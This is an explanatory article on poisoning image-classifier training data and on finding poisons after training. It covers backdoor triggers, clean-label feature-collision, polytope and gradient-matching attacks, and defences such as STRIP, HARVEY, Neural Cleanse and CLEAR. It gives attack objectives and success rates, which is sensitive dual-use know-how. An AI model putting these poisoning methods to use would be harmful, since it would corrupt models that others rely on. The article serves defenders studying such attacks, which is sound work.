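# Finding poisoned images in a training set after a model has been trained on it

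## What poisoned images are and how a dataset is cleaned after training

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the examples, or adds new ones, so that a model trained on the collection misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. Image collections are vulnerable because few organisations photograph and label everything they train on. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors among the ways poisoned data can get in. The crudest poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and ordinary testing exposes it. Subtler poisoning leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged and causes failures only on inputs the attacker cares about, so a developer who tests the model on normal pictures sees nothing wrong.

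A poisoned sample, or poison, is a training image that an attacker has altered or inserted to change what the trained model does. Sometimes the attacker also changes the image's label. Dataset cleaning means finding and removing these images so that the developer can train a model on the rest.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Between the pixels and the answer lie layers of simple arithmetic, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write as

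aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Layer i multiplies its inputs, aᵢ₋₁, by a table of weights wᵢ, adds constants bᵢ and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function φ. Its outputs, aᵢ, are called activations. The first layer's input is the image.

Training sets the network's weights. The developer feeds labelled images through the network in small batches and computes a loss, a number that is larger when the predictions are further from the labels. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Afterwards the developer measures accuracy on images that were not used in training.

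The loss is a sum over all the training images and does not distinguish correct labels from false ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) splits this sum for a poisoned dataset into one part for the clean images and one for the poisoned images. A large network has enough capacity to make both parts small at once, so it can learn the normal task from the clean images and the attacker's rule from the poisoned ones, with little conflict between them.

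A feature vector is the list of numbers, called activations, that an inner layer of a network produces for an image. Researchers most often take it from just before the final layer. In InceptionV3, a widely used image network, that list has 2,048 entries. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to more complex shapes, so two photographs of dogs can have feature vectors that are close together even if almost none of their pixels match. Much of dataset cleaning depends on measuring the distances between feature vectors.

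### A backdoor made with a yellow sticker

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model output the attacker's chosen class whenever an image contains a trigger, which is some pattern or change to the image. Gu and his co-authors built the standard example from 8,612 pictures of American road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They pasted a small yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of the stop signs, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training set. The trained network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

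In the trained network, groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. This is encouraging for a defender because, although a patch of a few pixels may be easy to overlook among thousands of images, the activations it causes show up in the feature vectors of the poisoned images.

In that experiment the attacker also ran the training, and in some of the related tests on handwritten digits the researchers had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked. An attacker who only contributes images can't control the training, but the attack can still succeed. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, repeated the patch attack on a common benchmark, changing only the training data. The trigger worked on every test image, and accuracy on clean images was 93.8%, compared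 with 94.1% without poisoning.

### An attack with no trigger

A triggerless targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen test image, which the attacker never alters. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to do it with correctly labelled pictures. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a fish, the target t, to pass for a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a dog, the base b, and searches for an image x that minimises

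‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives an image's feature vector. The first term pulls the feature vector towards that of the fish. The second, weighted by β, keeps the pixels close to those of the dog. A person who sees the result labels it "dog", quite properly. Training then moves the boundary between the classes so that this odd dog falls on the dog side, and the fish, which lies right beside it in feature space, goes over with it.

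Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on a network whose layers were all frozen except the last, a common shortcut called transfer learning. They ran the attack 1,099 times, with a different target and a single poison each time. It succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They acknowledge that the setup contributed to this perfect success, because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images. When they retrained every layer, a single poison failed in a test on small pictures with an airplane as the target and a frog as the base. The network adjusted its early layers so that the poison's feature vector was again close to those of the frogs, while the target's stayed close to those of the airplanes. On a task of telling birds from dogs, they needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target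 image, to reach a success rate of about 60%, and training still began from weights already fitted to clean data. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from random weights.

The road-sign poisons are dirty-label, because anyone can see that a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is mislabelled. The altered dog is clean-label, because its label fits the picture. Guo and his co-authors, who call the first kind "corrupted-label", distinguish the two by whether the attacker can assign labels. In a clean-label attack, the legitimate trainer assigns them. Backdoors come in both forms. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on twelve backdoor attacks, four of them clean-label. In one of those four, the attacker adds a wave pattern to images that already belong to the target class. Some attackers also plant cover samples,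 which carry the trigger but keep their correct label, to make the poisons harder to separate.

Checking each image against its label can catch dirty-label poisons if the dataset is small enough to inspect by hand. Clean-label poisons have correct labels, so the defender has to look for evidence elsewhere.

### The post-hoc workflow

Qi and colleagues observed that most earlier methods for detecting backdoor poisons follow the same four steps, which they named the post-hoc workflow. The defender first trains a model on the whole suspect dataset in the usual way, letting the attack succeed. The defender then uses this suspect model to compute some characteristic of every training image. This is often the image's feature vector, but it may be how stable the model's prediction is when the defender alters the image. The third step is to fit a decision rule to these values, and the fourth is to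 apply the rule to every image and flag those that meet it.

In a recent method, Yang and colleagues train ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on the suspect data and extract a feature vector for each image. They subtract from each vector the best-fitting blend of feature vectors from a clean reference set, by default 30 trusted images of the same class, leaving a remainder they call the characteristic. They then look for a class in which many remainders point in a similar direction, as they would if a single trigger had shifted them all, and flag the images whose remainders extend furthest in that direction. To test this on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, they removed the flagged images and trained again from scratch. The backdoor then worked on 0.54% of triggered test images, compared with 93.56% when they instead removed the same number of images from each class at random. This comparison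 rules out the smaller dataset alone as the reason the attack weakened.

Qi and colleagues also state the workflow as an optimisation problem:

maximise TPR(φ, θ, ξ) over ξ, subject to FPR(φ, θ, ξ) ≤ ε, where θ = A(D)

Here D is the suspect dataset, A the ordinary training procedure and θ the weights it produces. The symbol φ now stands for the characteristic, and ξ for the decision rule, which returns 1 for a suspected poison and 0 otherwise. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of poisons that the rule flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of clean images that it flags, and ε is the highest FPR the defender will tolerate. The goal is to catch as many poisons as possible without discarding more than that fraction of the clean images.

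Defenders can't solve this problem directly, because computing either rate requires already knowing which images are poisons. Working methods use something measurable instead, such as how neatly the feature vectors of a class fall into two clusters. The formula also shows that the workflow is vulnerable because training is fixed. The defender depends on a normally trained model representing poisons and clean images differently. Qi and colleagues found that this difference can fade when there are few poisons, that it varies between datasets, and that attackers can deliberately suppress it.

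Dataset cleaning also includes methods outside the post-hoc workflow. Some cleaners, such as Qi and colleagues' confusion training, alter the training run so that the model fits the poisoned images but not the clean ones. In the formula, the defender then chooses A as well as ξ. The best attainable TPR cannot be lower than before, because ordinary training is still an option, but a particular method may fall short of that optimum. Other cleaners don't use a suspect model. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on a separate dataset and uses its feature vectors to compare each suspect image with a handful that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned.

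"Post-training defence" usually means inspecting or repairing a finished model, rather than cleaning its training data. The user repairing the model may never have had that data. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), for instance, describes its method as a post-training analysis and applies it to ready-made models from a public collection. Rep一air fixes a single model, but cleaning produces a dataset, which Qi and colleagues consider its main advantage. A developer can inspect the data with a small network such as ResNet-18, then train a larger model of a quite different design on the remaining images.

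### Measuring an attack and a clean-up

An invented example helps define the measures. A training set holds 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker pastes a patch on a total of 100 images from nine of the classes and relabels them "frog". A model trained on this set assigns 855 of 900 patched test images to the frog class. The defender's method then flags 288 training images, of which 90 are poisoned and 198 are clean.

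| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 100 poisons among 10,000 training images | 1% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 855 "frog" answers from 900 patched test images | 95% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 90 flagged out of 100 poisons | 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 198 flagged out of 9,900 clean images | 2% |
| Precision | 90 poisons among 288 flagged images | 31% |

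The test images for the ASR exclude real frogs because the model would classify them as frogs anyway. A triggerless attack has only one target image per attempt, so its ASR is the share of attempts that succeed. Han and colleagues made 20 attempts for each setting, so each success changes their ASR by five percentage points.

An FPR of 2% looks small and yet more than two-thirds of the flagged images are innocent, because clean images outnumber poisons by 99 to 1. With a poisoning rate p,

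precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

and if the attacker had used 10 poisons instead of 100, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of about 4%. Readers should check which of the two quantities a paper reports. Han and colleagues give a "false-positive rate among removed", which is one minus the precision. In one of their tests the method found all 500 poisons in a set of 50,000 and removed 847 images on average. By their measure that is a rate of 41%; by the definition in the table the FPR is about 0.7%.

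The poisoning rate is also ambiguous, because some authors report it as a share of the target class rather than of the whole dataset. In the invented example, the frog class has grown to 1,100 images, and 9.1% of them are poisons. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) gives a general formula. If the class originally made up a share q of the dataset and the poisoning rate is p, the poisoned share of the class is p/(q + p). With ten equal classes and a rate of 10%, half of the target class is poison. In a clean-label attack, the poisons belong to the class from the start, so poisoning 1% of such a dataset poisons 10% of the class.

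The poisons' share of their class matters because many methods look for a minority among images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, the clustering method in that paper found 96% of the poisons at a poisoning rate of 5% but none at 10%, where they were no longer a minority. Having very few poisons causes a different problem for both the attacker and the defender. Some of the public models in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* trained at a poisoning rate of 1% reached an attack success rate of only 40% to 70%.

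A defence can also achieve a low ASR while discarding much of the dataset. One triggerless attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded in 95% of attempts with no defence. Han and colleagues' method reduced the ASR to 5%, as did EPIC, a defence that discards images during training. Their method removed 897 images on average, whereas EPIC removed 20,174, about 40% of the dataset.

### The benchmark datasets

Most published results come from three collections of very small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, 64 pixels square, in 200 classes. Researchers still relied on all three in 2026, partly because they require little compute, which let Yang and colleagues run every method ten times on every attack. Larger tests are much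 rarer, though Qi and colleagues included one on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

Results on these collections also depend on which attacks the researchers include. Yang and colleagues kept only configurations with an attack success rate above 80%, which is sensible for a test of detection. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they dropped three of the four clean-label attacks because their attempts did not reach that threshold. They averaged a true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 1% on those two datasets, but these averages are little evidence of how well clean-label poisons can be detected.

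LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned pictures from the web, has some 400 million images, 8,000 times as many as CIFAR-10. A detector with a false positive rate of 2% would wrongly flag about 1,000 clean images in CIFAR-10 and about eight million in LAION-400M. Poisoned images may also make up a much smaller share of a dataset that large. Han and colleagues cite a demonstration that an attacker could have misled a model by controlling 0.01% of such a dataset. At that poisoning rate, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% would flag more than 200 clean images for every poisoned one it found.

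## When to clean the dataset and when to defend during training or use

With poisons that rare, cleaning can make a developer discard hundreds of good images for every bad one, and some defenders have no dataset to clean. A defender can also act during training, on the finished model, or on each image that arrives once the model is in use. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) groups defenses in much the same way, but counts inspecting a finished model and repairing it as separate strategies. The choice depends first on what the defender has access to.

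| Point of action | What the defender must hold | What the defender gets | Cost | When the cost recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the dataset | The training images and labels, often a small clean reference set | A smaller dataset and a list of suspects | Training a suspect model, scoring every image, retraining | With each new dataset |
| Suppressing poisons during training | The training images and labels, control of training | One model | Longer training | With each model trained |
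| Inspecting or repairing the model | The model and some correctly labelled images | A verdict, sometimes a reconstructed trigger or a repaired model | Minutes to days, rising with the number of classes | With each model |
| Filtering inputs | A working model, the live inputs, some clean images | A decision to accept or reject each input | Several extra predictions per image | With every input |

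### Filtering inputs with STRIP

A trigger that overrides the content of any picture will usually also override whatever a defender adds to it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this weakness to filter inputs. It blends each incoming image with several clean pictures and runs the blends through the model. If the model still classifies the blends with high confidence, the filter rejects the image.

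In one demonstration, researchers stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 handwritten digits, relabelled those digits as 7 and trained a network on the full set. When they blended a clean 8 with other digits, the network's predictions varied with the digit they added. When the 8 had the square, the network classified every blend as 7.

The filter reduces this behaviour to one number,

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

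where N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n. H is an average entropy. It is zero if the model is certain about every blend, and about 3.3 if it always divides its probability evenly among ten classes. Strictly, the formula measures how confident the model is about each blend, not whether all the blends receive the same class, but a strong trigger produces both effects.

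The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. For one CIFAR-10 model, H averaged 0.97 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If H is normally distributed, about 1% of clean images fall below 0.28, so a defender willing to reject 1% of them would set the threshold there. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, the filter caught every triggered image in tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, but missed 1.85% of the digits with the square.

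Ten blends per image were enough for the traffic signs, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds. A service handling a million images a day would need about 1.7 extra hours of processing daily. It would also reject about 10,000 clean images, which the operator would need to handle another way, such as by sending them to a human reviewer.

STRIP depends on the trigger working in almost any picture. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a model whose trigger made it classify images from seven classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time but worked on fewer than 20% of ships and trucks. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such a trigger unless the defender already has triggered images to study. The evidence on triggers that cover the whole picture is mixed. Qi and colleagues consider STRIP's assumption false for many of them. STRIP did separate images overlaid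 with a translucent Hello Kitty from clean ones, but only narrowly, as the lowest entropy among clean images was 0.0035 and the highest among triggered images was 0.0024.

Later filters amplify an image's pixel values or alter the model's weights, then check whether the prediction stays the same. Defenders can also run these checks on training images to clean a dataset. Hou and colleagues found the checks unreliable for cleaning against "all-to-all" backdoor attacks, which relabel each poisoned image as the next class on the list, and "untargeted" ones, which give it a random wrong label.

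### Suppressing poisons during training with HARVEY

Networks tend to learn a simple trigger sooner than the varied content of clean pictures. Many training-time defences exploit this, usually by trying to pick out images that are safe to learn from. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) introduces HARVEY, which instead trains a network to respond to the backdoor and little else, then uses that network to sort the dataset. The method needs no clean reference set.

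The sorting uses a quantity called reverse cross-entropy,

L = C(1 − p(y|x))

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to the label y attached to image x, and C is a constant. L is small when the network confidently reproduces the label. HARVEY sets its threshold at C/2, so it suspects any image whose label receives a probability above one half. The procedure has four stages:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the data. Treat the half of the images with the lowest L as suspects.
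2. Train a new network on the suspects, then run one epoch that raises its loss on the remaining images, so that it unlearns the normal task. Sort the whole dataset again with this network and train further on the most suspicious half of the new suspects. Repeat for several rounds. In a CIFAR-10 example, the split settled after about ten.
3. Recover clean images from the final group of suspects. By this time the network favours the attacker's class so strongly that it also gives high probabilities to many clean images from that class. The network saved after the first round still retains some of the normal task and can separate them from the poisons.
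4. Train the final model on all the images judged clean.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average attack success rate across six backdoor attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.85%. Accuracy averaged 93.56%, compared with 93.73% without a defence. The sorting caught 99.7% of the poisoned images on average, but about a third of the images it rejected were clean. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training. DBD, an older training-time defence, took more than 19 hours on the same dataset.

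These results are strong, and the poisoning was fairly heavy. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of the dataset in five of the six attacks and half of the target class in the other, and none of the six was triggerless. Hou and colleagues found that during the first ten epochs of training under all-to-all and untargeted attacks, the network learned the backdoor more slowly than the normal task. A method that looks for images learned early has little evidence to use in those cases.

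HARVEY comes close to dataset cleaning, because a developer could save its list of accepted images and reuse it. Other training-time methods leave no such list. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains two networks side by side. The first learns only from images on which its predictions are unusually certain, which makes it a poison detector. The second learns from the rest, after the method blends the most influential region of each image with another image to break up any trigger. Later, the second network also learns from the suspicious images, which the method first relabels. This produces one protected model, and a developer who wants a different one has to run the procedure again.

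### Reconstructing a trigger from a finished model

Someone with a finished model can search it for a trigger without seeing any training data. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the attacker's class. Changing a few pixels should therefore be enough to make the model assign every image to that class, while any other class should require much larger changes.

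For each class in turn, the method looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel. An image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

and the method searches for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the model, y the class under examination and ℓ the classification loss, which is small when the model assigns x′ to y. The second term penalises large masks. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern still misled the model on more than 99% of the images.

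The defender then looks for a class with an abnormally small mask. Suppose a ten-class model needs masks of 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115 pixels for nine classes and 12 pixels for the tenth. The median size is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, the usual correction for a normal distribution, gives about 14.8. The smallest mask is 85.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 85.5/14.8, or about 5.8. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its mask is unusually small and its index exceeds 2.

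All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean models stayed below 2. The reconstructed trigger was often close to the real one. For the traffic-sign model, it covered 14.7 pixels, compared with 16 in the original. But on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 clean classes along with the infected one. The full search of that model took 5.2 hours. Stopping early on unpromising classes reduced this to 1.3 hours. The estimated time for the most complex models was up to 17 days.

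A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can repair the model fairly simply by pasting the trigger onto clean images, keeping their correct labels and training the model a little longer, so that the trigger loses its effect. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that the reconstruction isn't always good enough for this. In large models, Neural Cleanse often detected the backdoor but did not recover the exact trigger. In small models, it often missed the backdoor, but reproduced the trigger well when it found one. Their own repair method doesn't need the trigger. It retrains the model to make its feature vectors as different as possible from the original's while keeping its accuracy on trusted images. Using trusted images equal to 1% of the training set on CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% on ImageNet, the method repaired every poisoned model they tested and lowered accuracy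 by at most 2%.

Neural Cleanse remains a standard test for backdoors. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) uses a version that spends 300 steps on each class and adds a penalty for ragged masks. But attackers have had years to design attacks that evade it. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes one with faint triggers. The infected class's anomaly index ranged from 0.09 to 1.76 on six datasets, below the threshold of 2. A low index is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. Even a successful repair may not last. Hou and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived repair and became active again.

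### When there is no trigger to find

An input filter can't detect a triggerless attack, because the attack leaves the test image unaltered. Trigger reconstruction also fails, because no small pattern makes the model assign other images to the attacker's class.

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) tested this in *CLEAR* by training models under several targeted attacks, including the one used to alter the dog picture, and examining them with STRIP, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors. None of the four detected any of the attacks.

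A finished model can still contain evidence of such an attack. The boundary between two classes has to bend around the target image, which leaves a small pocket of the wrong class among images of the right one. CLEAR searches for these pockets in feature space. Each search starts from five feature vectors of clean images in one class and shifts them to try to make the model assign their average to another class while still assigning all five to the original. If more than half of the searches succeed, CLEAR reports an attack. It detected 87% to 100% of the attacked models on CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs, and 60% to 95% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The published detection tables cover only attacked models, so they don't show how often CLEAR would flag a clean one.

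CLEAR can also patch the model by retraining its last layer on clean images and correctly labeled pocket points. After patching, at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 and car models attacked through transfer learning still misclassified their targets. When the attack involved retraining every layer, the figure ranged from 5% to 40%, depending on the attack. But neither the detector nor the patch identifies the poisoned images, so the attack may return if the developer trains again on the same data.

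Cleaning the dataset targets the cause of the attack, which is the altered training images. They remain in the dataset whatever the test image looks like, so the defender can search for them and remove them.

### When cleaning is worth doing

Cleaning makes most sense for a developer who holds the training data, got some of it from outsiders, and expects to train on it more than once. The case for cleaning is stronger if someone could profit from having one particular image misclassified, because input filters don't protect against this. The case is weaker for a team that took and labelled all its own photographs, or that needs only one model and controls its training.

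The developer must also be able to tolerate the cleaner's errors. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* that their cleaner, Telltale, flagged at least 95.52% of the poisons and at most 0.61% of the clean samples in all their tests, without a clean reference set. At the worst of those rates, cleaning a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 poisons would miss about 22 poisons and discard about 300 clean images. Twenty-two poisons may be too few to sustain a backdoor, but some of the attacks by Shafahi and colleagues worked with only one.

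Most datasets have probably never been poisoned, and a cleaner that discards many images from an unpoisoned dataset makes the model worse with no benefit. Gao, Peng and colleagues criticise an earlier cleaner, ASSET, for its false positive rate on clean datasets. A cleaner that finds only some of the poisons can still be useful because, as Qi and colleagues point out, some training-time defences need only a portion of them to work from.

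Cleaning the dataset does not help if the backdoor came from somewhere else. *Poison-then-Hide* describes a backdoor that comes with a pretrained vision encoder (a ready-made network that turns images into feature vectors) and becomes active when the user fine-tunes the encoder. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) places a backdoor in the design of the network. In a small test on 20 images, STRIP could not distinguish the triggered versions from the originals. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that an attacker who can change a model's weights directly can make a backdoor harder to detect and to remove than one planted through data.

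### Four decisions

A company that collects labelled pictures and sells them to many model builders should clean its data. It doesn't control its customers' training, and inspecting their models would mean starting again with every new architecture, as Gao, Peng and colleagues argue. The company needs to clean each dataset only once, and the list of suspect images may help it trace a dishonest contributor. Zhao and Wressnegger's timings allow a rough comparison. HARVEY added 0.43 hours to the training of each CIFAR-10 model, while training one suspect model in the ordinary way took 0.52 hours. If every customer ran HARVEY separately, two models would already need 0.86 extra hours, more than that single training run, leaving aside the time needed to score the images.

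The buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have the training data, so can't clean it. The practical course is to run trigger reconstruction and a pocket search, then repair the model with trusted images even if both find nothing, since both miss some attacks. An input filter then adds some protection. These steps are not enough for a system on which people's safety depends, because the seller controlled the training and could have changed the weights as well as the data. Gao, Peng and colleagues recommend that users of security- or safety-critical systems train their own models, and the buyer should do so if possible.

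When a deployed model fails, the team should first save the image that caused the failure and an exact copy of the model. One wrong answer isn't proof of an attack, since unpoisoned models make mistakes too. If the team still has the training data, it should trace the failure back to the training images responsible, remove them, and retrain on the rest. Repairing the deployed model in the meantime is reasonable, but it should not replace this search, because a repair leaves any poisons in the dataset for the next training run. An input filter is worth adding if the saved image contains a possible trigger, but it would not have stopped an unaltered photograph.

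A service that can't go offline should start with a filter, which needs only the model's outputs and can run beside it. If the operators can reconstruct a trigger, they can build a second, more specific filter from the neurons it activates. Wang and colleagues propose the second filter as a way to gain time for patching the model, and suggest that some applications could return a safe default answer instead of a rejection. Meanwhile, the operators can clean the data and train a replacement on other machines, then switch to it once it passes its tests. Until then, the service remains vulnerable to triggerless attacks unless the operators patch a copy of the model with a method such as CLEAR and deploy it.

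The last table compares the four defences by type of attack. Where the table names a method, the result applies only to that method and the attacks its developers or critics tested it against.

| Attack | Cleaning the dataset | Suppression during training | Inspecting or repairing the model | Filtering inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data; trigger works on almost any image | Effective in many tests; Telltale flagged at least 95.52% of poisons | HARVEY kept the ASR below 2% | Neural Cleanse found all six early backdoors but missed a 2024 attack | STRIP missed 0% to 1.85% of triggered inputs |
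| Poisoned data; trigger works only on certain classes | Telltale handles it; several older cleaners do not | Not among HARVEY's six main attacks | Basic trigger reconstruction is unreliable | STRIP appears ineffective |
| Poisoned data; all-to-all or random wrong labels | Many cleaners fail; FLARE targets these attacks | Weak if the method relies on poisons being learned early | Poor fit for Neural Cleanse, which expects few infected classes | Checks for a stable prediction are unreliable |
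| Triggerless attack on one chosen image | Can work, as Han and colleagues' method did | Can work, as EPIC did in the same test | Neural Cleanse found none; CLEAR found 60% to 100% | STRIP found none |
| Backdoor placed in the weights or architecture | No help | No help if the developer starts from the altered network | Possible, but harder than for poisoned data | STRIP missed the architectural backdoor |

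## Stealthy attacks that other defences miss

A team can check a suspect dataset and model by inspecting the images for signs of tampering, comparing each image with its label, filtering live inputs, or searching the trained model for a small trigger. Every attack below passes at least one of these checks, and attacks that use no trigger can pass all four. But an attack only works if it changes what the network learns, so the poisoned images usually leave a trace in the training set that a defender can try to measure.

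### Feature collision

The altered dog described earlier looks like a dog but has a feature vector close to that of a fish. This attack is called feature collision. To see why training on one picture changes the answer for the other, take a network whose final layer computes a score

s(x) = w·f(x) + b

where f(x) is the feature vector, w and b are the layer's weights, and a positive score means "dog". For a poison p and a target t,

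|s(p) − s(t)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖f(p) − f(t)‖

so if the feature vectors nearly coincide, the scores do too. A network that has not yet trained on the poison scores it as a fish. This contradicts the poison's label and produces a large loss. Training reduces the loss by raising the poison's score, and the target's score rises with it. The target isn't in the training set, so no term in the loss corrects its score directly.

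In a transfer-learning experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, a single poisoned image turned the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. The median probability that the poisoned networks gave to the wrong class was 99.6%, so an operator who reviewed only uncertain answers would have missed most of the errors.

Retraining every layer turned the boundary by only fractions of a degree. The early layers changed instead, moving a lone poison back among the images that shared its label. The attack then needed a group of poisons varied enough to pull the target into the wrong class. The trace that poisons leave therefore depends on which network the defender uses to examine them. In a network that has never trained on them, they lie among images of the target's true class, but in the suspect model they may lie among images with their own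 label and look normal.

### Bullseye polytope

Feature collision works best when the attacker knows which network will produce the feature vectors. Another network may place the same poison far from the target. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes a way round this, called Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisons. Suppose the target's feature vector is a weighted average of those of k poisons:

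f(t) = Σⱼ cⱼ f(pⱼ), where cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cⱼ = 1

Therefore, s(t) = Σⱼ cⱼ s(pⱼ). If the network gives every poison a positive score, the target's score must also be positive, even if no poison is very close to the target.

Convex Polytope's objective can't improve further once the target is just inside the region the poisons enclose, and a slightly different network can leave the target outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives each of the k poisons a weight of 1/k, which puts the target near the centre. This raised the success rate by 26.75% on average when the victim retrained every layer. The attack can also use poisons made from several photographs of the same object. In transfer learning with only the last layer retrained, these poisons worked on 49.56% of new photographs of that object. A triggerless attacker therefore doesn't always need to know in advance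 exactly which picture the model will receive.

The attack leaves a group of correctly labelled images gathered around an image from another class. A defender can look for images whose labels differ from those of their neighbours, but this works only while clean images outnumber the poisons nearby. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that the check can fail if there are more poisons than images in the target's true class. It is also weaker if the target belongs to no class in the dataset, such as an unlisted object that the attacker wants to get past a scanner.

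### Gradient matching

Suppose an attacker wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular suitcase as safe. The simplest method is to add a picture of it, labelled "safe", to the training set, but a reviewer might notice. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) shows how to make correctly labelled pictures that have nearly the same effect on training.

Each training step changes the weights θ to θ − αg, where g is the gradient of the training loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. Let gₐ be the gradient of the attacker's loss, which is small when the model gives the target the wrong class. For a small step,

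new attacker's loss ≈ old attacker's loss − α(g·gₐ)

so the attacker's loss falls whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The attacker starts with images that already belong to the wrong class and alters their pixels, within a fixed limit, to maximise

cos(gₚ, gₐ)

where gₚ is the sum of the poisons' gradients. The victim then lowers the attacker's loss while trying only to fit the training data. The clean images contribute to g too, so good alignment among the poisons doesn't guarantee success.

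These gradients cover the weights of every layer, which helps the attack work on a network trained from random weights. The attacker needs one trained network to make the poisons, but not the rest of the victim's training set. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues compromised a 34-layer network by altering 0.1% of the images, changing no pixel value by more than 8.

Gradient-matching poisons don't have to collide with the target in the last layer, so they can be harder to find there. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) reports that methods which look for outliers in that layer are less reliable against gradient matching. Its own method uses the mean and variance of the activations in many layers, where effective poisons shift towards the target's class. Most poisons without this shift had failed to influence the model. However, the paper covers transfer learning,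 and gradient matching is most dangerous when the victim trains from scratch.

Results from a neighbour check in Han and colleagues' benchmark fit this account. When the pixel changes were largest, the check found an average of 219 of 500 bullseye-polytope poisons, but only 56 of 500 gradient-matching poisons.

### How often the triggerless attacks succeed

The same benchmark gives success rates on CIFAR-10 with no defence. Each attack used 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set, and Han and colleagues made 20 attempts for each limit on pixel changes.

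| Attack | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 | Limit of 22 | How the victim trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15% | 25% | 35% | Transfer learning |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 100% | 95% | Transfer learning |
| Gradient matching | 75% | 95% | 100% | From random weights |

The rows don't compare the attacks on equal terms, because the attackers had different knowledge. The feature-collision and bullseye-polytope attackers knew the pretrained network the victim would use, while the gradient-matching attacker knew only the design and the training procedure. Estimates from twenty attempts are also imprecise. Fifteen successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%, and the rise for feature collision from three successes to seven could be chance. The gap between feature collision and bullseye polytope is far too large to be chance.

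Feature collision did far better in Shafahi and colleagues' own transfer-learning test, which favoured the attack. Gradient matching's success rate also varies with the test. Aghakhani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on CIFAR-10, using networks trained from scratch, in which gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time and the other attacks less than 3% of the time.

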